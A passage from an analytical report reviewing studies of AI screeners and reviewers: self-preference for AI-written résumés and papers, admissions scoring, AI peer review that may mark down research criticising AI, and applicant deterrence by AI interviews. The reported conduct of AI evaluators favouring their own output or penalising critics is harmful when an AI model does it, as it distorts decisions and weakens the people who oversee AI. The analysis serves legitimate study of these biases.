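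self-preference = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives 0.82. In other words, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and an equally good human one 9% of the time. The larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. These figures are easy to misread as the share of comparisons that the AI text won, which would be 83% to 91%. (Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the abstract, with a range of 68% to 88%.)

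For the second control, 18 people recruited online compared summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B still chose their own summaries in pairs where the human raters preferred the human-written one. Only three people rated each type of comparison, with 30 pairs each, so this is a small check.

Neither control fully accounts for how much information the summaries contain. In one example from the paper, a job seeker's summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for resolving network issues. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé mentions two languages, a degree, and jobs as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The screener was told to judge relevance, skills and experience, and GPT-4o's version contained more of all three. In a real application, the screener would have found those facts in the rest of the résumé. Xu and colleagues partly addressed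 this by having the models polish the existing summaries instead of writing new ones, which leaves little room for new facts but still improves the prose. Self-preference generally fell, but for some models it still exceeded 90%.

The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates entered a pool twice, once with their own summary and once with one written by the screener, and the screener chose four of the ten entries. Averaged over three screeners, the AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. If these percentages are ratios, the AI-written versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two under an unbiased screener.

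Real applicants compete against other people, not copies of themselves, so the advantage of AI-written text may shrink, as the sceptic penalty did.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference outside hiring in *AI–AI bias*. They gave models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked the models which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote their versions from that list. The AI text therefore had little information that the human text lacked, which makes this a cleaner test than the one with résumé summaries.

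The researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them which version AI had written. They counted a preference as bias only where models chose the AI version more often than people did.

| Item and author of the AI text | People chose AI text | Models chose AI text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
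| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap was largest for products, where the human and AI versions contained the most similar information. People mildly preferred GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers, so some of the models' preference for those abstracts may reflect better writing. However, the evidence on human preferences is weak. It comes from 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

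Many of the models also tended to choose whichever text came first. GPT-4 did so for about 73% of the film summaries. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so this tendency could not create a false preference for AI text, but it could make a real one look weaker. Suppose a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Over both orders, it chooses the AI text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). The true preferences could therefore be stronger than the table shows.

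### Do models recognise their own writing?

Xu and colleagues attribute their results to self-recognition, a model's ability to distinguish text it wrote from other text. They cite earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that models better at this also favour their own text more. When Xu and colleagues told the screeners to focus on content and ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, the preference fell from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3-70B. This drop is compatible with self-recognition, but the instruction could also have made the models give less weight to style, whether or not they recognised their own text.

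Their comparisons between models fit less well with the explanation that models favour text they recognise as their own. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 39 points. After the regression controls, only DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own summaries over those of both other models, by 12 and 15.5 points. When human ratings were used to measure quality, no model's preference for its own summaries over another model's was statistically significant.

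Evidence from medicine also counts against self-recognition as the explanation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that all the models tested as judges of medical answers ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer reduced this effect by about 8%, though it should have strengthened it if the models were favouring answers they recognised as their own. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own, which looks more like a shared taste in writing than recognition of an author.

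Researchers have identified some of the features that AI screeners prefer in job applications. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* measured features of 5,500 AI-written cover letters, such as length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement. These features explained almost exactly as much of the remaining variation in scores as the identity of the model that wrote the letter. Screeners rewarded similarity to the advertisement by far the most, and they also agreed in rewarding assertive language and penalising anger. A person can write a letter with these qualities unaided, so the advantage probably comes from a style that AI produces easily rather than from AI authorship itself.

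Some researchers doubt that models favour themselves much. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model which could not answer a question correctly is also a poor judge of answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose that one. They counted as self-preference only the difference between this rate and the rate at which the judge chose its own wrong answer. In repeats of four earlier studies, guessing accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

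The correction did not remove all self-preference. On one set of open-ended requests, three small versions of the Qwen 2.5 model had none left, but the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters kept 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. Employers would be more likely to use models of those sizes or larger. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no sign of self-preference after excluding two of its ten judges, which barely distinguished good work from bad and gave inflated ratings.

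These objections mostly concern whether a model favours its own text over other models' text. They do not explain why models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time when people chose them 36% of the time. For someone who writes her own application, the general preference for AI text is the relevant one. The main weakness in the evidence for it is that nobody has measured it with complete applications from different real candidates.

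### When every applicant uses AI

If all applicants used the same tool in the same way, none would gain an advantage from it. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* comes close to testing this case. In the study, eleven models wrote a cover letter for each of 50 candidates for ten jobs, and no candidate wrote a letter unaided. Nine models then scored the letters on a ten-point scale.

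The choice of writing tool mattered a little. When screeners saw only the letter, letters from the most favoured model gained 0.45 points and those from the least favoured lost 0.53. When screeners also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. Some self-preference remained, ranging from practically none for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the worst combination, the stronger 25 candidates used a small free model and the weaker 25 used a favoured commercial one. About two of the stronger candidates then lost their place in the top half because of the tool. About two more would have lost theirs anyway, because adding letters changed the ranking even when everyone used the same model.

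Such reshuffling can be large. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, presented 102 invented candidates in several ways without changing their qualifications. They made the résumés wordier, turned bullet points into paragraphs, simulated file-conversion errors or had an AI polish the prose. Across the six small models they tested as screeners, these changes altered 28% to 46% of the decisions about which of two candidates was better. A change from a tie to a narrow lead counted as an altered decision. They did not measure whether polished résumés did better. Random changes of this sort make selection less accurate but do not favour heavy or light users of AI.

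When every applicant uses AI, readers also can no longer tell from a letter who made an effort. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* cites Galdin and Silbert, who studied the platform Freelancer.com and estimate that employers hire high-ability workers 19% less often once AI makes written applications easy to produce. If being good at a job includes being able to catch an AI's mistakes in it, this could weaken oversight even if evaluators have no bias towards AI text.

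### University essays

In university admissions, AI-written essays seem to do better with automated scorers than with people. ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test, found that its scoring program e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher marks than human raters did. The essays consistently scored higher than human-written ones on language features, even when their arguments were fairly thin.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a similar result for school-leaving exams in Estonia. In a small test, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 exam essays, and a GPT grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points and the remaining one 26. The same grader gave students an average of 18.2 points, while human graders gave them 13.95. GPT-4.1 may write excellent exam essays, or the grader may have favoured a familiar style. Having people grade the 20 essays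 blind would show which is more likely.

The best evidence on real applicants comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. A commercial detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT's release as AI-written. By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one flagged essay, although the programme prohibited AI-written essays and applicants had to sign a statement that they had complied.

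The researchers had an LLM score the essays on seven qualities, from grammar to commitment to public service. They weighted these scores to match the ratings of five admissions officers as closely as possible, and the weighted scores correlated with the officers' ratings at 0.70. By this measure, essays improved markedly after ChatGPT appeared. Grammar, style and clarity improved more than substance did.

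Each AI-written essay was nevertheless associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, after adjustment for about 400 applicant characteristics. For the typical applicant who used AI, the total was about 3.5 points. Among applicants with essays of equal quality, the difference was about 6 points. The admissions office used no detection software, but given one AI-written and one human essay, its staff would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after adjustment for quality. Once the researchers accounted for this suspicion, whether an AI had written the essay made no measurable difference, so an applicant who wrote like a chatbot without using one could have suffered the same penalty.

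The LLM scorer also gave lower marks to the essays that staff thought most likely to be AI-written, but the difference was smaller than in the staff's own marks. If it had replaced the staff, applicants who used AI would probably have done better.

*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) found an association in the same direction in 81,663 undergraduate applications to a selective American university. In the 2024 cycle, applicants whose essays looked more like LLM text had lower odds of admission. At the level that marked heavy use, the odds were about 11% lower for better-off applicants and 22% lower for those who received a fee waiver because of financial need. The method estimates how closely an essay resembles LLM text, so it cannot establish whether a particular applicant used AI. Applicants who were weaker in ways that grades and test scores do not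 capture may also have used AI more.

AI-written text can help or hurt an applicant, depending on who or what evaluates it. AI scorers tend to reward it, while admissions officers tend to mark down text they suspect is AI-written. When software ranks the applications and staff choose from the top of the list, both effects apply. Staff can mark down an AI-written essay that the software ranked highly, but they don't see the human-written essays that it ranked too low.

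### Do people who write with AI check it less?

None of these studies of AI-written applications tested how well applicants check AI output. Their findings about who uses AI provide some indirect evidence, but it does not point clearly in one direction.

Many applicants seem to use AI for reasons that have little to do with trusting it. In the master's programme, 69.3% of international applicants submitted an AI-written essay in 2025, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. Younger applicants used AI more, but use was mostly unrelated to test scores and undergraduate subject. Lee and colleagues found more use among poorer applicants, and suggest that these applicants use LLMs in place of the tutors and essay coaches that richer families can afford. If people use AI mainly because they are writing in a second language or cannot pay for an editor, favouring them does not obviously change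 how carefully the selected group checks AI.

Research that Lee and colleagues review gives more reason for concern. Students can rely on an LLM's suggestions without thinking much about them, and heavy use may reduce the mental effort they put into writing. But these findings are about effort on one's own work, and somebody who puts little into a covering letter may still be strict when overseeing an AI system that refuses insurance claims.

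Using AI could also make people better at checking it, because a person who works with a model every day sees many of its mistakes. Whether this happens probably depends more on how people use AI than on how much. The neutral candidate in Mao and colleagues' experiment, who routinely reviews what AI drafts, would count as a heavy user and gets regular practice at checking, while an applicant who pastes in the first draft gets none. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people do use AI differently, with students from richer families giving models more sophisticated instructions and gaining more from them. But skill at getting a good draft is not the same as skill at finding an error in one. A screener sees only the finished letter and can't tell how the applicant produced it.

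The covariance formula from the beginning shows how large the effect could be. Let *p* be the share of applicants who let AI write for them and *r* the number of times more likely they are to get through. Let *d* be the share of careful checkers among them minus the share among other applicants. Then

change in the share of careful checkers = *d* × *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1))

Suppose half of the insurer's applicants use AI, and *r* is 1.6, the largest advantage in the shortlisting simulation. If 45% of the AI users and 55% of the others are careful checkers, the share of careful checkers falls by 1.15 percentage points, from 50% in the pool to just under 49% on the shortlist. If those two percentages were swapped, the share would rise by 1.15 points. The change would be about a third of a point if 90% of applicants used AI, and zero if all of them did.

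This route therefore looks weaker than a direct penalty for sceptics, since it needs both a strong preference for AI text and a large difference in checking between users and non-users. That difference might grow as AI use spreads. When half of applicants write unaided, many of them just haven't got round to using AI, but if only one in ten does, a larger proportion may distrust it, and some of those people may be unusually careful checkers. If this guess is right, it would partly offset the shrinking advantage.

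Measuring *d* directly would not be difficult. Xu and colleagues let their models rewrite only the summary, partly because a model that rewrites someone's work history may invent facts. An employer or researcher could test whether applicants catch such errors by giving each one an AI-written version of her own résumé with a few false details, such as a wrong date or a qualification she doesn't have, and asking her to correct it before submission. Applicants know their own careers, so the number of errors left would mainly reflect how carefully they had checked. Comparing that number with how much each applicant uses AI would show whether the people whom AI screeners favour are better or worse at catching AI's mistakes.

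## How AI reviewers treat critical research and grant proposals

Academic researchers also find AI's mistakes, often ones that developers and users have missed. Someone who shows that an interview system misjudges applicants with a stammer can influence what employers buy and what regulators investigate. To keep doing this work, she needs publications and eventually a grant. Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper or proposal, largely determines whether she gets them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that peer review influences researchers' careers, funding and future opportunities. If AI reviewers marked down research on AI's faults, fewer people could build a career on it, and institutions would later have fewer experts to hire as auditors and advisers.

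AI already writes many of the peer reviews in machine learning, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, cite an estimate that about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were entirely AI-generated. Many studies of AI reviewers use ICLR papers because the conference publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers.

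### Papers on bias, risk and limitations

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which AI wrote half of the papers and all of the reviews. The study took 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same keywords. The models searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote everything up. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so a model predicted the results. Three AI reviewers then scored each paper, read simulated author replies and scored it again, and an AI chair added a seventh score. Papers that averaged at least 6 out of 10 were accepted.

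The simulated conference accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94. Many papers scored near the acceptance threshold, so a difference of less than 0.3 points moved a lot of them across it.

People did not share this preference when Li and colleagues asked them to judge the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead, without telling them who had written each paper. Of the 30 judgements, two per pair, 17 (56.7%) favoured the human paper, 10 (33.3%) favoured the AI paper and three were ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The AI reviewers were also most likely to have been wrong about these pairs, so the result can't show how often people would disagree with the AI reviewers overall. Six of the 13 judges had never reviewed a paper, and three were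 co-authors of the study.

Some of the AI papers' advantage may also come from their predicted results. Real experiments often produce messy or disappointing numbers, which a model can avoid by making its numbers up. Style probably matters as well, as it seems to with résumés. The average score of human papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after an LLM polished 40% of their text.

In later rounds, AI revised the rejected papers in line with the reviews and resubmitted them. Every AI-written paper was accepted within two revisions, but 5% of the human papers still failed after five. Most relevant to oversight, Li and colleagues noticed that low-scoring human papers often dealt with critical subjects such as bias, risk, adversarial attacks and limitations. They counted negative words in the abstracts and found that human papers with more of them received lower scores, while AI-written papers with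 more of them received higher scores. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers are biased against critical statements, at least when an author doesn't frame them positively.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The list of negative words includes "risk", "harmful" and "stereotypes", but also "gap", "drop", "challenging" and "sparsity", which appear in many abstracts that criticise nothing. An abstract saying that a new method closes a challenging performance gap would count as more negative than one reporting that a chatbot invents citations. The ten topics also differ in vocabulary. Papers on hallucination, for example, are likely to contain more of these words than papers on image generation, so the correlation may partly reflect how the reviewers scored different topics. ICLR's human reviewers had also given the human papers that never got in only about 5 out of 10, although the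 conference had accepted one of them.

One sample review in *LLM-REVal* suggests a narrower explanation, that reviewers who expect a remedy will mark down any paper that only diagnoses a fault, whether or not the fault is in an AI system. The paper under review tested whether LLMs make unfair predictions from tabular data. The simulated reviewers called the problem important but complained that the paper mainly confirmed known biases and proposed no new remedy. The paper's average score was 5.14. A general preference for remedies would still hurt people who audit AI, because most of their work is diagnosis.

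*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that 12 models gave 898 papers with those from human reviewers. Most models gave higher scores than people did. For ICLR 2025, the difference was often large in areas such as machine-learning systems and causal reasoning, but in AI safety and fairness it was smaller or varied more between models. A smaller increase in one area lowers its papers' rankings relative to those in other areas. This pattern may not be a response to criticism of AI, since neuroscience and reinforcement learning, which are not known for criticising AI, also had smaller gaps, and many safety and fairness papers propose improvements to AI. The ICLR 2025 sample was also small, with about 300 papers from some 20 areas, or roughly 15 per area.

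A more direct test would change only what a paper criticises. Researchers could rewrite an audit that found errors in an AI system so that the same errors came from conventional software. They could also reverse the result, so that the AI system passed. If AI reviewers scored the original lower than both alternatives, that would be good evidence of a penalty for criticising AI.

### An apparent favouritism that mostly disappears

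Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, show how easily a comparison of average scores can mislead. They analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences and estimated from word frequencies how much of each text an LLM had written. They called a text AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. For ICLR 2024 and 2025, the average ratings were:

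| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both AI-assisted papers and other papers, but the increase seemed larger for AI-assisted papers. After adjustment for research area, the difference between the two increases was 0.376 points, far more than chance would explain.

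But the four averages come from different sets of papers. If the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews were better than the other AI-assisted papers, those reviews would seem lenient even if they were accurate. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the ratings of 10,945 papers that had received both an AI-assisted and a human review. The ratings in AI-assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for human ones. The extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers had shrunk to 0.096 points (p = 0.058).

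Even these 0.096 points need not be favouritism. AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than human reviews to weak papers, whoever had written them, and hardly more generous to the rest. To measure quality, the researchers set aside one human review of each paper. By that measure, 52% of the AI-assisted papers were weak, with a rating of 3 or lower, compared with 27.5% of the human papers. Suppose reviewers add 0.45 points to every weak paper and nothing to any other. The average bonus is then

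AI-assisted papers: 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23

human papers: 0.275 × 0.45 = 0.12

The imaginary reviewers pay no attention to who wrote what, but the difference is still 0.11 points, slightly more than the 0.096 observed. When Sharma and colleagues compared papers of similar quality, they found no significant difference in any of the four quality groups.

The same arithmetic applies to reviews that AI writes without human help. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7. Relative to human reviewers' scores, its scores were 0.625 points higher for AI-assisted papers than for human-written ones. But a reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would also appear to favour whichever group human reviewers had rated lower. In the table, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers 0.97 points lower, so this reviewer would appear to favour those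 papers by 0.97 points.

So the extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers is poor evidence that AI reviewers prefer AI-assisted text. Leniency towards weak papers still helps AI-assisted papers as a group, because more of them are weak. Getting AI reviewers to distinguish weak papers from good ones would address this leniency, whereas disguising AI style would only address favouritism.

Some favouritism may remain, because regressions that compared different papers of middling quality still showed extra leniency of about 0.5 points. The comparison within papers found no significant effect for papers of that quality, but it included only 131 that were AI-assisted. These results also don't refute the simulation's figures of 78% and 49%, because AI had written entire papers in the simulation instead of helping with them.

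Differences in quality or topic are a bigger problem for the finding about negative words, because they could lower critical papers' scores even if the AI reviewer has no aversion to criticism. ICLR's human reviewers had already scored the submissions in the simulation, so one check is to subtract each paper's human score from its AI score and see whether the difference falls as papers become more critical. The difference might even rise if people rate critical papers below average, because a reviewer that gives every paper a 6 or a 7 would raise those papers' scores more than others'.

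### Confidence, prestige and appendices

AI reviewers consistently give higher scores to confidently worded papers. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 ICLR papers, with the same scientific content. Six models reviewed each version separately. Depending on the model, the confident version received the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version. On the original papers, Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers more closely than those reviewers agreed with one another, so a model can agree well with humans on average and still have a strong bias.

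This could disadvantage careful critics of AI if they hedge more than other authors. Someone who checks results thoroughly knows many ways the results could be wrong and may say so. But the experiment did not compare critical papers with favourable ones, and criticism can be stated without hedging, as in "The system invented a third of its citations." The hedged versions also had far more hedging expressions than the originals (13.6 per thousand words, compared with 1.5), so few real authors would face the full penalty.

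Some AI reviewers also respond to an author's status when they can see it. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) attached invented author details to 252 papers and had nine models review them. All nine favoured highly ranked universities, though most comparisons ended in ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored accepted papers higher under the higher-ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. The models also favoured senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications in top venues over authors with none.

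*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in other sciences. The researchers had GPT-4o mini assess ten published papers from a leading journal, attributing each to Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities. As editor, the model scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1% lower. As reviewer, it recommended rejecting them slightly more often, but the researchers consider most of their results on rejection fragile. All ten papers were good enough for a leading journal, so few of the model's decisions were close. Status might matter more for borderline papers.

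Both studies used models that are now old. If the bias persists in newer models, it would hurt a doctoral student who audits AI at a little-known university and help a famous professor who does the same work. Its effect on oversight depends on where AI's critics work, which neither study examined. Conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers largely avoid the problem.

The newest models draw on appendices far more often than human reviewers have. Ghosh and colleagues asked two models from OpenAI's GPT-6 generation and two from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 generation to review 800 papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. For papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62% of the models' criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of criticisms in human reviews from 2020 to 2023. An AI matched each criticism to the part of the paper it drew on, so these figures contain some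 errors, but the difference is too large for the errors to matter much.

Human reviewers often criticised a paper's opening pages, where authors explain the problem and why it matters, but the models almost never did. A paper that exaggerates what an AI system can do, or exaggerates a danger, might therefore keep that framing. But AI reviewers may be better than people at catching a wrong number on page 30, which is useful if the number describes how safely a system performed. Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct or how they affected scores. They found that the share of criticisms in posted ICLR reviews that were about the appendix had reached 27.6% by the 2027 conference. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that human reviewers were adopting the models' criticisms.

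### A trial at a real conference

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested whether rules on reviewers' use of LLMs change which papers are accepted. For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed that reviewers could use LLMs to understand the paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The organisers randomly chose 10% of these papers and assigned them only to reviewers who were not allowed to use LLMs at all. Kim and colleagues report that the conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale.

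In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using an LLM reported using one anyway, and 36.5% of those with limited permission reported at least one forbidden use. The rules still changed behaviour somewhat. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, an AI detector classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. The trial therefore compared lower and higher levels of AI use, and it suggests that a moderate increase in AI assistance doesn't make reviewers noticeably kinder or harsher overall.

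The overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether critical papers fared worse, because it would have stayed the same if AI assistance had led reviewers to accept fewer critical papers and equally many more of the others. Kim and colleagues could check by splitting the results by subject, but they would detect only a large effect. If one paper in twenty criticized AI, the smaller group would contain about 84 such papers, and their acceptance rates in the two groups would have to differ by around ten percentage points to stand out from chance.

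### Grant proposals

None of these experiments used grant proposals, so none shows how AI scoring treats a plan to study AI's faults. The findings on papers apply only partly to proposals, because a reviewer can examine a paper's results, whereas a proposal mostly describes planned work. Confident wording may therefore count for more in a proposal. The applicant's status may also count for more, since funders usually know who is applying and have good reasons to consider what she has done before. An AI reviewer that overvalues a long publication record would be hard to distinguish from one following the funder's criteria.

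Judging by the survey at ICML, a funder that forbids its reviewers to use AI may not prevent them from using it. If a funder uses AI to score proposals, a narrow range of scores could make a small bias matter more. At ICLR, human reviewers' ratings of human papers had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, whereas ratings split evenly between 6 and 7 would have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose 100 equally good proposals compete for ten grants, half of them are for research that looks for faults in AI, and the reviewer takes 0.17 points off each of those. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, the penalized proposals would win about 4.6 of the ten grants on average instead of five. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and the penalty is still 0.17 points, they would win about 3.5.

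Critics can also lose funding because a funder doesn't want their research. For example, a ministry might want its AI programme to produce commercial products and tell its reviewing software to give proposals about risk low priority. Proposals to audit AI systems would lose out, but a civil servant following the same instructions would reject them too. Any preference that remains under neutral instructions is the model's own. To measure it, the ministry could write pairs of proposals with the same applicant, budget and methods, one planning to test an AI system for faults and the other to extend its uses. The model would then score every pair with and without the instruction about risk. The ministry's policy would be responsible if the testing proposals scored lower only with the instruction, but the model would be contributing if they scored lower without it as well.

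Crude filters can reject proposals that nobody meant to exclude. A funder that wants to stop paying for research on social inequality might search proposals for the word "bias" and also reject an engineer's proposal to study measurement errors in medical AI. Because the software would have followed its rule correctly, a better model would not help unless the funder also changed the rule.

Funders can also favour critics by reserving money for testing AI systems, so that these applicants compete only with one another. A model that rates optimistic research more highly could still influence which of them win, but not how much money goes to finding AI's faults.

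## Who applies, who leaves and what employers ask for

A funder can reserve money for people who test AI systems but, like an employer, it can choose only among those who apply. If the woman who rechecked every automated refusal reads that an AI will interview her and decides not to apply, no screener will rank her. If she is hired, she may leave a year later because her managers want faster approvals. And an insurer that asks for enthusiasm about AI can fill a department with enthusiasts even if all its recruiters are human. This fits attraction-selection-attrition, an old theory in organisational psychology that organisations grow more uniform because they attract, choose and keep similar people. An AI screener's preferences may therefore have little to do with how lenient a department is.

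### When an AI will judge the application

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, set up a small job market with 1,191 people in the United Kingdom. The job was adding two-digit numbers. Each person wrote a short application and then decided four times whether to apply, once for each way of scoring the applications. Applicants earned £16 if they ranked first in a group of four and nothing otherwise, while people who did not apply received £4. Applying therefore paid more on average only for someone with a better than one-in-four chance of coming first.

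| Who scored the application | Men who applied | Women who applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human | 33.11% | 33.39% |
| A human who had seen GPT-4o's score | 32.44% | 31.02% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing the human's score | 30.95% | 29.83% |
| GPT-4o | 29.95% | 28.81% |

When GPT-4o replaced the human entirely, the share who applied fell by 3.2 percentage points among men and 4.6 among women. That is about a tenth of the men and a seventh of the women who would otherwise have applied. When a human made the final decision, the declines were small enough to be due to chance.

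The researchers had also measured people's competitiveness by letting them choose between fixed pay for each correct sum and a tournament that paid only the best of four. They attribute the fall in applications mainly to people who avoided the tournament. This is true of the men, whose application rate fell by 4.5 percentage points among those who avoided the tournament and by about one point among those who chose it. It is less clear for the women, whose rate fell by 4.2 points among those who avoided it and by 5.4 points among those who chose it, although the second figure comes from only 184 women and could be due to chance.

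Irlenbusch and colleagues asked about trust in AI after the decisions, though they did not measure scrutiny. Competitive people reported more trust than others, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The application rates imply that competitive people made up about 57% of applicants under human scoring and 61% under GPT-4o. That four-point difference would raise the applicant pool's average trust by only about 0.015 standard deviations, which is too little for an employer to notice.

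The analysis could still have missed a larger effect. People who trusted AI more were not noticeably more likely to apply, but that result combines all four ways of scoring. It can't show whether people who distrust AI withdrew specifically when GPT-4o did the scoring, the result that would matter for oversight. The researchers could check this with the data they already have.

The deterrent effect can be bigger among real jobseekers. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among either those told that people would do the matching or those told nothing.

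But AI evaluation can also attract applicants. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job and invited 726 interested people to a written online interview. They told some that AI would evaluate their answers and others that a hiring team would. When a hiring team was to evaluate the answers, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the interview. When AI was to evaluate them, the completion rate was 18 points higher for women and 13 points lower for men. Women made up 29% of those who finished in the AI group, compared with 22% in the hiring team group, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

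The fieldwork ended in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so people may have thought of AI evaluation differently then. The setting probably matters too. In a separate survey of people who work in technology, women were twice as likely to expect bias against themselves from a human evaluator as from an AI. Women had less reason to expect such bias in an anonymous adding task, where Irlenbusch and colleagues found that hiding applicants' gender made no difference. A woman who prefers an AI evaluator because she expects men to underrate her is comparing the AI with a biased person. As an overseer, she might still check its work as strictly as anyone else.

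### Is it the AI or the interview?

Companies often introduce AI evaluation together with a more tedious interview, so applicants who drop out may be avoiding the interview rather than the AI. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a study of 3,296 applicants for technology jobs. One group only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Of those invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% took part. Of those asked to record answers to on-screen questions with no interviewer present, 40% finished.

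Among applicants asked to do recorded interviews, the researchers told half that AI would evaluate them and half that people would. The completion rate was about three percentage points lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. So nearly all of the deterrence came from the recorded format. In a separate survey, people said that recorded interviews seemed less fair and that they expected to face more rivals. If an employer introduced recorded interviews marked by AI and lost half of its applicants, the AI would probably not be the main cause.

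About 75% of applicants invited to an AI interview on the platform micro1 never completed it. Aka and colleagues found that traits such as education, experience, gender and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16% of those who had skipped the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had taken it and failed. The researchers think people who completed the interview were mostly keener to find work.

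They did not measure applicants' attitudes to AI, and when so many people drop out, a small difference in attitude can greatly change who remains. Suppose half of the people invited are careful checkers. If 22% of them complete the interview and 28% of the others do, careful checkers make up 44% of those who remain. That drop is nearly as large as the one from 50% to 43% in the first example of a biased screener, and it happens before the AI has scored anyone. One short test of checking, given to everyone who applies, would show whether the real difference is anything like this.

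### Choosing between an AI and a human interviewer

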